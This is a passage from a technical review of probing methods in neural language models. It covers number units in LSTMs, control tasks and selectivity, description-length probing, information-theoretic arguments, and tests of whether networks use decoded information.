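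Agreement accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on the nonsense ones. The starting figures are slightly below the published ones, perhaps because the published ones were averages over five models. The effect lasted through the sentence and spread to the gates, which the researchers had not edited. They also checked that the model's predictions for other words hardly changed. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the model at first scored "suggest" slightly above "suggests", with log scores of −5.70 and −5.75. After the edit, "suggests" scored almost the same, at −5.69, but "suggest" had dropped to −6.44.

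The first increase is a net gain of three out of 41 original sentences, which is too few to prove much. The second, a net gain of 18 out of 369, is more convincing, although the nine nonsense variants of each sentence are not independent tests.

Giulianelli and colleagues present the result partly as a way to improve language models. But the shift used the correct label, and anyone who already knows the subject's number doesn't need the network to work it out. The experiment is better evidence about whether the network uses the information, because changing the state at the subject changed the model's preference at a verb several words later. The researchers don't report a test that pushed the state towards the wrong number, which would have been a useful comparison because it should lower accuracy.

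They also do not report a control with a random direction. In 650 dimensions, a random unit vector typically has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{650}$, or 0.04, along any given direction, so a random shift of the same length would probably have done little. Later work on transformers supports this. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) replaced the part of a model's activation along one direction with the corresponding part from a contrasting sentence, and measured the effect on the next word as a log odds-ratio. Across 29 linguistic tasks in the model pythia-1b, the average effect was 3.66 for a probe's direction, 2.07 for the first principal component, which is found without labels, and 0.03 for a random direction.

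A stricter control intervenes along a direction from a probe fitted to shuffled labels, which extends Bullinaria's use of random groups to interventions. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) runs both controls, with shifts the same size as in the real intervention.

Even with good controls, this kind of edit would not show which unit changes affected the verb. The probe's weight vector has 650 entries, and the edit shifts every unit with a nonzero weight, but perhaps only a few of those shifts had an effect.

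### Two units out of 1,300

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of the same network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured agreement accuracy after each ablation. They built test sentences, such as "the boy near the car greets the guy", from fixed templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns.

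Only two units, both in the second layer, consistently reduced accuracy to around chance when ablated, on sentences with an attractor between subject and verb. A dash in the table means accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Beginning of sentence | Full network | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy near the car | 99.2% | – | – |
| the boy near the cars | 87.2% | 54.2% | – |
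| the boys near the car | 92.0% | – | 48.0% |
| the boys near the cars | 99.0% | – | 78.3% |

Unit 988 mattered only for singular subjects and unit 776 only for plural ones. Ablating unit 776 reduced accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3% on the natural sentences that Linzen and colleagues collected. Ablating unit 988 had no comparable effect on those sentences, so the researchers would probably have missed that unit without the controlled templates.

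They then plotted the two units' gates word by word. When a singular subject appears, unit 988's input gate opens and the unit stores a strongly negative value. The input gate then stays mostly closed, which keeps out the attractor, and the forget gate stays near 1, which preserves the stored value until the verb. Unit 776 does the same for plural subjects. The weights from both units to the output layer separate singular verb forms from plural ones. Hupkes and colleagues had doubted that plots of single cells could provide this kind of explanation. Ablation made it practical by narrowing 1,300 candidate units to two.

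The probe's accuracy of 0.91 would not have identified these units. Its weights might not have either, because Hupkes found that probes on the arithmetic networks spread weight over units they did not need.

The number units also show that the misleading case in the eleven-unit example could really occur. These units encoded the subject's number in a stable form from the subject to the verb, so a probe trained at the subject could have read the number from them. If the probe transferred poorly, it must have relied mainly on other units.

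### Units that follow the latest noun

Ablating single units can also miss information that several units carry, because the others can compensate when one is removed. In simple sentences such as "the boy greets the guy", no single ablation hurt performance much, even though the network has to store the subject's number there too.

Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear model to predict the subject's number from the cell states at the subject, leaving out units 776 and 988, and tested it on later words in sentences with an attractor. They scored it by AUC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a fully reversed ranking. The score was high at first and fell to zero around the attractor, so this decoder tracked the most recent noun instead of the subject. Decoders that used only unit 776 or only unit 988 kept high scores throughout.

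The researchers identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. In 1,000 comparisons, ablating all ten harmed agreement in the simple sentences significantly more than ablating ten random units did. The decoder thus revealed a second mechanism that the network uses and that single ablations had not revealed. The researchers trained this decoder only at the subject, so the other units may still carry the subject's number in another form that a decoder trained after the attractor might have found.

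The two studies also disagree about what causes errors. Giulianelli and colleagues traced many of them to a faulty encoding at the subject. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the two number units almost always held the right number, even when the network chose the wrong verb, and suggested that the short-range units had interfered. Both explanations could be right, because the studies used different sentences. Lakretz and colleagues built theirs from templates, with a small set of nouns that were clearly singular or plural. Giulianelli and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia, which has subjects like "conservation refugees" and "5 paragraphs" that Linzen and colleagues had found among their own networks' errors. Neither team tested its explanation on the other's sentences.

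### From tree depth to the gates

The number units need a signal for when to hold a value and when to release it. Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units tracked the structure of the sentence, and looked for them with a linear probe that predicted syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are".

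Depth tends to increase with position in the sentence, a confound that also weakened Elman's embedding plot. The researchers therefore chose 4,033 words for which the two were uncorrelated. A linear regression on all the hidden units predicted depth with an R² of 0.85 on held-out data (a correlation of about 0.92). They did not run the same regression on an untrained network, although depth was largely decodable from Chrupała and Alishahi's untrained LSTM.

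However, they used the regression mainly to find candidates. A small group of units had exceptionally large weights, and ablating the whole group reduced accuracy on sentences with an attractor. The reduction was significant in four of five comparisons with random groups of the same size, and marginal in the fifth (p = 0.052).

Unit 1150 stood out in this group. Its activity rose from the subject to the main verb and then dropped abruptly, even when a relative clause with its own verb came between them. A probe for depth had led to the unit, but the unit seemed to track whether the main subject's verb was still to come.

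Unit 1150 could control the number units, 776 and 988, through its outgoing weights. Its weights into their forget gates were 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for the other connections into those gates, and its weights into their input gates were 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below average. When unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their values when new nouns appear. Lakretz and colleagues call this a "remember flag".

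Ablating one unit at a time had not singled out unit 1150, and the probe identified it only as one of several candidates. The evidence for its role comes from combining the probe with activity plots and the network's weights. The researchers do not report a direct test, such as ablating unit 1150 alone or fixing its value to see whether the gates respond. Still, the unit stays active across an embedded verb and connects strongly to those gates, which is hard to reconcile with a network that relies only on the order of nouns.

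### Singular as the default

Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found an asymmetry between singular and plural that probes and ablations had not revealed. They studied the same network and templates with a method that splits each activation into the part due to a chosen source and the rest. When they kept only the contribution of the constant terms in the gates, the model almost always predicted the singular verb, so it was right for 98.8% of sentences like "the boy near the cars" and for none like "the boys near the car". When they kept only the contribution of the subject, it was right for all the sentences with plural subjects like "the boys near the car".

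The network therefore has a singular default built into its weights and predicts a plural only when the subject provides evidence for it. Frequency in the training text doesn't explain this, since the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common as the singular forms. A two-class probe could hardly have revealed a default, because it places singular and plural at opposite ends of one direction. Jumelet and colleagues also complained that diagnostic classification can test only one hypothesis at a time.

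### One number at a time

In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) examined 20 Italian LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. They found units with similar dynamics in 19 of them, so the number units were not specific to one training run. In seven of these networks, one unit represented both singular and plural, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. On average, ablating two units was enough to reduce accuracy to chance for plural subjects with a singular attractor. Ablating more reduced it to about 10%, meaning the networks chose the singular verb about 90% of the time.

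Transformers can also rely on a small number of components to track agreement. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), Yao, Boguraev and colleagues found that 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that moves information between word positions, carry most of the agreement signal in pythia-1b. The signal passes through one dimension of the head's output. Many more neurons were involved early in training, and their number kept falling after accuracy had levelled off.

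With so few units, an LSTM should be able to hold only one number across a long gap. Lakretz and colleagues tested this prediction in 2020 on the Italian equivalent of sentences like "the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids", where the network must hold the number of "girl" for "loves" while also holding the number of "son" for "avoids". When the two subjects differed in number, the network did better than chance on the outer verb but worse than chance on the inner one. When nothing separated the inner subject from its verb, the network stayed above chance on that verb, presumably with help from the short-range units. Italian students also made more errors on the inner verb, but they remained above chance.

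A probe for depth would not have predicted this failure. A linear model could decode quite accurately from the English network how many phrases were open at each word. But handling nested agreement also requires a separate memory for each open subject, and the Italian networks seem to have had only one that could keep its value past an attractor.

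## 2018 to 2022: has the network represented the structure, or has the probe learned it?

Lakretz and colleagues accurately predicted syntactic depth from an LSTM's hidden units with a linear probe. But the probe was trained on examples labelled with depth, so its accuracy reflects both what the network represents and what the probe learned. The problem is worse with more flexible probes, because if a hidden state preserves the words of a sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough examples can learn to compute any property of the sentence from that state, whether or not the network ever did.

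From 2018, some researchers tried to separate the network's contribution from the probe's by changing the network, the labels or the measure of success. Others argued that there was no such distinction to make.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

In 1965 Thomas Cover published an exact count of what a linear classifier can fit. Take $N$ hidden states in general position, which means without accidental alignments such as three points on a line in a plane. Give each state one of two labels. If the probe has $d$ adjustable numbers, including its constant, the share of the $2^N$ labellings that it can fit perfectly is

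$$\frac{C(N,d)}{2^N} = \frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometric theorem to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826. For four points in a plane, $d$ is 3 and the formula gives 7/8, so a line can separate 14 of the 16 labellings. When the points are the corners of a square, the two it cannot separate are XOR and its reverse.

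The probe can fit every labelling as long as $N$ is no larger than $d$. That limit is 16 states for the Amsterdam group's GRU, which has 15 hidden units, and 651 for the language model used in the agreement studies, which has 650 units in each layer. At twice the second limit, 1,302 states, a probe on 650 units can fit exactly half of all labellings. The share falls sharply around this point. By the approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, it is 99.8% for 1,200 states but only 0.4% for 1,400.

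A perfect fit to 1,000 states of that language model would therefore be no evidence that the network represents the structure, since a probe could fit almost any labels equally well. Testing on held-out data exposes this kind of memorising. For example, *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) used probes to sort the activations of 13 language models into three classes. Accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across the models with the real labels, but averaged 0.332, almost exactly chance, after the experimenters shuffled them.

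Testing on held-out sentences does not expose a probe that memorises words, because the same words appear in the test set. A probe that learns in training to label the states at "cabinet" as "noun" will be right about most occurrences of "cabinet" in new sentences, even if the network has never grouped the word with other nouns. This works as long as the states at "cabinet" resemble one another, which they usually do because the network has just read the same word. Memorisation works well for parts of speech. In a standard corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text, giving each word its most frequent tag from the training data is right 89.9% of the time.

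### What untrained LSTMs preserve

That figure comes from Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does*. They trained each LSTM on news text to predict the next word, translate into German, predict the neighbouring sentence, or reproduce the input. For comparison, they included LSTMs with random weights.

Zhang and Bowman's probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units and took one hidden state at a time as input. In separate tasks, it predicted the corresponding word's part of speech, from 45 tags, and its supertag, one of 1,327 labels that specify how a word combines with its neighbours. For example, the supertag for "running" in "she was running the office" specifies an object to the right and a subject to the left. They also varied how many labelled sentences the probe could learn from.

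| Task | Probe's training data | Most frequent tag for each word | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all of the probe's training data, the untrained LSTM came within about 3 points of the best of the trained networks on parts of speech and within 8 on supertags. The best trained networks were all bidirectional language models. With 1% of the data, roughly 400 sentences, the untrained LSTM fell below the most-frequent-tag baseline, clearly for parts of speech and just barely for supertags. The trained network lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags.

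Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network, given enough examples, had memorised which tags go with which combinations of neighbouring words. To test this, they trained probes to identify the word a fixed number of steps away, choosing from about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Probes on the untrained networks did better at this than probes on any trained network. So a better record of the surrounding words cannot explain why the trained networks did better at tagging. The probes on trained networks may still have used word identity, but the experiment does not measure how much.

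It is not so surprising that random recurrent weights preserve recent input. Kolen had found useful clusters in untrained networks in 1994, and Zhang and Bowman point to reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a random recurrent network untrained and train only the readout. But the result changes how to interpret differences between layers. In the untrained LSTMs, as in most of the trained ones, parts of speech were easier to decode from the first layer than from the second (93.8% against 90.3% in one network). Blevins and colleagues had reported a similar ordering in some of their networks, and part of it may come from stacking LSTM layers, regardless of training.

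Training can make a probe less accurate than it would be on an untrained network. Probing for parts of speech reached 92.1% accuracy on the best layer of an LSTM without attention that had been trained on five million sentences to reproduce its input, compared with 93.8% on the untrained network. Training can discard word information that a strong probe would have used.

### Random labels for word types

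In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) kept the trained network and changed the labels. They studied ELMo, a language model with bidirectional LSTM layers that was then a popular source of word vectors. For their control task, they assigned each word type a random tag, matching the overall frequencies of the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word appeared. If "cabinet" was assigned "adverb", it was labelled an adverb in every sentence.

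Nothing in English connects the words that happen to draw the same tag, so a probe can succeed only by learning the list word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

These are the results for part-of-speech tagging from ELMo's first LSTM layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
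|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Someone who looked only at the real tags would have thought the two probes equivalent. Even the linear probe learned the random tags for well over two-thirds of the words in the text, far more than people who recommend linear probes for their simplicity might expect.

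Limiting the probe to ten units barely reduced its accuracy on the real task, plausibly because words with the same real tag already lie near one another in ELMo's states, so a few directions are enough to separate the tags. Random tags put neighbouring words in different classes, and the probe needs many more directions to separate them. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes at the time, but it did not consistently help. In the probe with one hidden layer, it lowered selectivity slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1.

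Hewitt and Liang built a second control for dependency edges, where the probe has to identify each word's parent in the parse tree. The control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules, which attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A bilinear probe, which scores a pair of states as $h_j^\top A h_i$, got 89.0% of real edges and 82.4% of random ones, for a selectivity of 6.6. Dropout helped in this case, raising selectivity to 16.7. The probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% of real edges and 93.0% of random ones. Its extra accuracy on real edges could mean that ELMo stores part of the tree in a form that a bilinear function cannot extract, or that the probe learned more of the parsing itself, and selectivity cannot distinguish between these explanations.

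High control accuracy shows that a probe *could* have relied on a list of words, but not that it did so on the real task. Hewitt and Liang therefore compared the probes' errors. The probe with a hidden layer often mistook singular proper nouns ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", for plurals, while the linear probe did so much less. They hypothesize that the stronger probe detected "looks plural" and "is a proper noun" separately and combined them into a category that ELMo had not assigned. However, the same probe was better than the linear one at telling adjectives from nouns.

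The control also tests for only one way a probe can solve the task itself, which is by memorising an answer for each word. It would not have caught the weakness in the arithmetic experiments, where a linear probe could have added up partial results that the GRU stored separately, without memorising any symbol.

For subject-verb agreement, a suitable control would assign each subject noun a random label and train a probe to recover it from the network's state several words later. If the probe succeeded, the state would still contain the noun's identity, and a probe for number could have memorized which nouns are plural. The main agreement studies predate control tasks and included no such control.

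### ELMo's layers in two different orders

Several groups had found that parts of speech were slightly easier to decode from ELMo's first LSTM layer than from its second. With a linear probe, Hewitt and Liang got 97.2% accuracy from the first layer and 96.6% from the second. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second, which reverses the order.

They suggest that because the first layer is closer to the input, its states make the word's identity easier to recover, and a probe can use that identity as a clue to the tag. They also ran an untrained bidirectional LSTM on ELMo's trained word vectors. With the stronger probe, this network scored 97.1%, against 97.0% for ELMo's second layer, so judging by accuracy alone, the second layer's training would seem to have contributed nothing. But selectivity was 1.6 on the untrained network and 8.8 on the second layer.

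The second layer's higher selectivity does not show that it represents parts of speech better, because selectivity on a fixed task also rises when a layer retains less information about word identity. If two sets of states encode the tags identically but one also contains a clean copy of the word, a probe reads the tags equally well from both. It learns the random labels much more easily from the set with the copy, so that set gets lower selectivity. In ELMo, selectivity rose by 5.4 points only because control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%; accuracy on the real tags also fell slightly. The ranking of the layers also depends on the task and the probe. With the bilinear probe for dependency edges, the first layer had higher accuracy and, by half a point, higher selectivity.

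In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) turned this dependence on the representation into a general objection. Using GPT-2, a transformer language model, they compared ordinary probes with a method that learns a sequence of vectors to place before the input instead of training a classifier. These vectors steer the frozen model towards answering with a tag.

| Method | Trained GPT-2, real tags | Trained GPT-2, random tags | Random GPT-2, real tags | Random GPT-2, random tags |
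|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

On a GPT-2 with random weights, the learned prompt did hardly better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%), so it seems to learn very little by itself. Yet on the trained model, its selectivity was the lowest of the three methods. Li and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, control accuracy would not depend on the network, but it dropped sharply for all three methods when they replaced the trained GPT-2 with a random one.

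In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, by contrast, the linear probe learned random tags better from the untrained LSTM (75.7%) than from ELMo's first layer (71.2%). However, the two studies used different baselines. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above, while Li and colleagues reset everything. The first comparison therefore measures what training added to the recurrent layers, and the second measures what it added to the whole network. Papers call both baselines "random" or "untrained", but their scores are not interchangeable.

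### Counting bits instead of errors

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, objected to using accuracy to judge probing results. Zhang and Bowman had needed small training sets to separate trained from untrained networks, and Hewitt and Liang had needed small probes to separate real from random tags. Voita and Titov proposed a single measure, description length, that accounts for both training set size and probe size.

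Suppose Alice has the hidden states and their tags, and Bob has only the states. Alice wants to send Bob the tags in as few bits as possible. If both already had a trained probe $p$, she would need about $-\log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$ bits for each tag, so confident correct predictions would make the message short. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message needs extra bits to make up for that.

In the *online* code, Alice sends a small first block of tags without any help from the states. Both of them train the same probe on that block, use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With $K$ possible tags and blocks ending at $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the length is

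$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights learned from the first $t_i$ examples. In their experiments the first block was 0.1% of the data, or about 950 tags at 5.5 bits each. A probe that learns quickly from few examples makes all later blocks cheap. The *variational* code instead charges for the probe's weights directly, and it charges less for weights that need little precision. It also removes units that do not earn their cost.

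Voita and Titov repeated the tagging experiment with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one of the least selective probes in the earlier study. The lengths here are for the variational code, in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
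| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, as expected, since a random tag depends only on the word while a real one can depend on the sentence. The code for the real tags was still much shorter. On layer 1, the accuracies differed by less than six points, but the code for the random tags was more than five times as long. After pruning, the probe's two hidden layers kept 55 and 35 units for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random tags.

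Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Accuracy ranked the random task above the real one in eight of ten probe settings on the word vectors, while code length never did. Layers 1 and 2 differed in accuracy by only a fraction of a point, and changing the random seed alone could reverse their order, but the code for layer 1 was consistently shorter. Selectivity, however, was higher for layer 2. Code length for the real tags reflects how easily a probe can get the tags from a layer by any method, whereas selectivity is lower if the layer also makes words easy to memorise.

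The comparison with untrained networks showed a smaller difference than the one with random tags. On a second dataset, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random matrices. Encoding the tags took 483 thousand bits with the word vectors alone, 273 thousand with the random network and 209 thousand with the trained one. Randomly mixing in context therefore gave about three-quarters of the trained network's saving over the word vectors. For coreference, deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code was slightly shorter for the random network than for ELMo's second layer (54.3 against 56.8), but the online code was shorter for the trained layer.

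A description length depends on the hidden states, but also on the family of probes that Alice and Bob agree on, their assumptions about likely weights, and the amount of data over which they spread the bits used to describe the probe. The last three stay the same within one experiment, so comparisons there are fair, but a figure of 85 thousand bits has no meaning outside that experiment. The method is still in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

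### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the whole project of restraining the probe. They took probing to be an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits that a representation $R$ gives about a tag $T$. If $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag beforehand and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average number of bits per tag that a probe $q$ needs, then

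$$I(T;R) \;\ge\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe gives a lower bound, and a better probe gives a tighter one. On this view, researchers should use the most accurate probe available, however large, and the question of whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task is a false choice.

In the four-point XOR example, a linear probe can do no better than give each label a probability of one half, so its bound is zero bits. A probe with a hidden layer reaches the full one bit. Pimentel and colleagues would call the linear probe's result a bad estimate, even though the stronger probe has to compute the XOR itself.

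They then argue that a network's vectors can contain no more information about the tags than the sentence did, because processing cannot add any. If, as they assume, no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, processing loses no information either, so the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the plain text. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of English and reveal nothing about the network.

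As Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge, this assumption ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If each shared word halves the distance between two states of an SRN, as in the earlier example, then after 24 words a difference of 1 shrinks below $10^{-7}$, about the limit of a standard 32-bit number near 1. Such a network loses information about how a long sentence began. LSTMs can avoid this by keeping their forget gates open, so the assumption is more reasonable for them.

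Pimentel and colleagues agreed that probes need baselines and proposed *control functions*, which remove information from the representation. Their control function replaced each vector with an ordinary word vector for the same word. The difference in information between the two vectors is the gain from context. They estimated this gain for BERT, a transformer, in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best. For English parts of speech, the gain was 0.16 bits out of 3.61. For English dependency labels, it was 0.55 bits, or 12%, the largest share of any language tested.

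In six of the eleven languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was negative, for example −0.13 bits in Turkish. In theory the gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector determines the word. Even the strongest probes they could find failed to extract information that their theorem guarantees was there. They attributed this to limited training data and concluded that the field should define *ease of extraction* rigorously, but did not attempt a definition themselves. This is a large concession, because if ease of extraction matters, so does the choice of probe.

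They had three complaints about control tasks. First, a language in which every word has one fixed tag does not resemble a natural language. Second, the ideal solution is a lookup table, which would be wrong only on some words missing from the training data. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although learning a vocabulary is a large part of knowing a language. Third, they thought the mistakes with words like "Systems" called for a better probe, not a weaker one.

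Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction in the same mathematical terms. The bound above already leaves room for it, because a probe's loss splits into two parts:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the uncertainty that remains given the representation, and the second is how far the probe's predictions are from the true probabilities $p$. A single score mixes the two. Zhu and Rudzicz also found that control tasks and control functions have the same error, apart from terms that do not affect the choice of probe, and that in practice the two criteria largely identify the same probes as good.

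Total information is therefore the wrong measure of what a recurrent network has computed, and the probe needs some limit. None of these papers derives that limit from the network under study. The natural candidate is to restrict the probe to what the network's own next step or output layer can read, which raises the question of whether the network uses the information at all.

### Adapting the control

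Control tasks have since become a routine check. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) report that a probe with a hidden layer scored 96% on parts of speech and 63% on random tags, and they judge the selectivity of 33 points sufficient. They trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real probe had needed. Random tags may take longer to learn than real ones, so the control score may be too low.

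*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. That leaves out the essential detail, which is that the label belongs to something that recurs in the test set. If it doesn't recur, the control can only come out at chance and tests for nothing beyond ordinary overfitting. Several recent adaptations have this weakness:

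- *Cosine Misleads* (2026) gives each question in a visual benchmark a fixed random answer from A to D. Unless the same question appears in both training and test data, selectivity there is little more than accuracy minus 25%.
- *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) extends control tasks to probes that predict numbers, such as the probability of a word pair. It draws the random targets separately for the training and test sets, so memorising a pair does not help.
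- *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains transformers and Mamba models to track states such as the parity of a string of bits, and shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. Control accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of what position alone predicts, while the real probes for parity scored almost 100%. This does rule out a probe that relies on position, but not one that recognises recurring inputs.

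*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* also shuffles labels, but as a further control it fits the same kind of probe to short character sequences from the input, without using the model. The gap between this probe's score and that of the probe trained on the model's states gives some idea of what the states add to the wording. Gelderloos and Chrupała used a similar control in 2016, when they predicted word boundaries directly from the last few phonemes.

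Some tasks have no word types to randomise. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) built a control task for parts of speech in six languages. Selectivity was positive at every layer in five of them, but not in Igbo, which is poorly represented in the models' training data. For news topics, which belong to the whole text, they instead used an untrained LSTM, and for names, which can span several words, they used copies of their models with random weights. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses no control task when probing how language models count characters, on the grounds that a token's identity gives the probe no basis for the answer.

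Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) make the most careful adaptation in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning and inserted each one into a run of the same model that had to answer at once. They then used a linear probe to predict from each state whether inserting it would produce the right answer. States from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often than late ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

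They therefore built two controls around position. One gives all states at the same position a single random label, just as Hewitt and Liang did for all occurrences of a word. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other link between states and labels. They measured the probes' performance by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, the real probe scored 0.84, the first control 0.62 and the second 0.55. Position was partly readable from the states but accounted for little of the result. For Qwen 2.5 7B on one task, judging causation, the real probe scored 0.52, slightly below the first control.

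## 2018 to 2023: is decoded information used by the network?

Control tasks and small probes guard against a classifier that learns the task itself, but even a perfectly selective probe could decode a property that never affects the network's output.

The studies of agreement in LSTMs intervened on the network to test whether it used the decoded information. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted the hidden state along a probe's gradient, and Lakretz and colleagues ablated single units. Most other probing studies relied on probe accuracy alone, and from 2020 several papers tested how well that accuracy indicates whether the network uses the information.

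### Tense in a task that cannot use it

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained sentence encoders on natural language inference, the task of classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Three were bidirectional LSTMs, which built the sentence vector from the last hidden state, the average of all the hidden states, and the highest value of each unit, respectively. A fourth encoder added up the word vectors.

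They made a property useless for the task by keeping only pairs of sentences that had the same value for it. One training set had 69,652 pairs with every main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help the encoder choose between answers. For comparison, they trained another encoder on an equally large sample in which tense varied. They then used a probe with 200 hidden units to predict tense from the vectors of new sentences, with different verbs in its training and test data so that it could not rely on memorised verbs. They did the same for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

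Always giving the same answer would score 50% on each property. The probes scored as follows:

| Encoder | Property in the encoder's training data | Tense | Subject number | Object number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, last state | varied | 80.4 | 81.5 | 72.7 |
| LSTM, last state | constant | 78.4 | 78.9 | 72.8 |
| LSTM, average | varied | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| LSTM, average | constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
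| Sum of word vectors | varied | 82.4 | 76.6 | 75.5 |
| Sum of word vectors | constant | 82.2 | 75.7 | 74.4 |

Keeping a property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Much of the information came from the encoders' word vectors, which had been pretrained on other text. When the last-state LSTM started with random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy on tense was 63.9% if tense had varied and 62.9% if it had not. The sum of word vectors scored about 61% in both cases, so a probe may need little more than hints from other words in the sentence. Ravichander and colleagues did not include an untrained LSTM, which would have shown how much of the 63% came from training.

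The similar scores do not prove that any of these networks ignored tense. Nobody knows how often ordinary inference problems depend on tense, and the encoders trained on varied tense may not have used it either. Tense also varied somewhat in the data meant to hold it constant, because the rules that selected past-tense sentences agreed with the probing dataset's labels only 89% of the time.

An artificial task avoids both problems. Ravichander and colleagues trained an LSTM on pairs of strings in which the second "follows" from the first if both begin with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c* at a random later position in a random half of the strings. The LSTM needed only the first letter of each string, yet a probe on its last state predicted well above chance whether the string had contained a *c*. LSTMs with 10 to 600 units did equally well on the task, but the probe was less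 accurate on the smaller ones. The SRNs of the early 1990s had also kept more unnecessary information about their path when they had spare units.

### Projecting a property out of the hidden state

With real text, researchers rarely know what a task requires, but they can remove a property from the network's activations and see what changes. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed a way of doing this called iterative nullspace projection. They wanted to stop classifiers from basing decisions on attributes such as gender. For a property with two values, the method works as follows:

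1. Train a linear classifier, with weight vector $w$, to predict the property from the activations.
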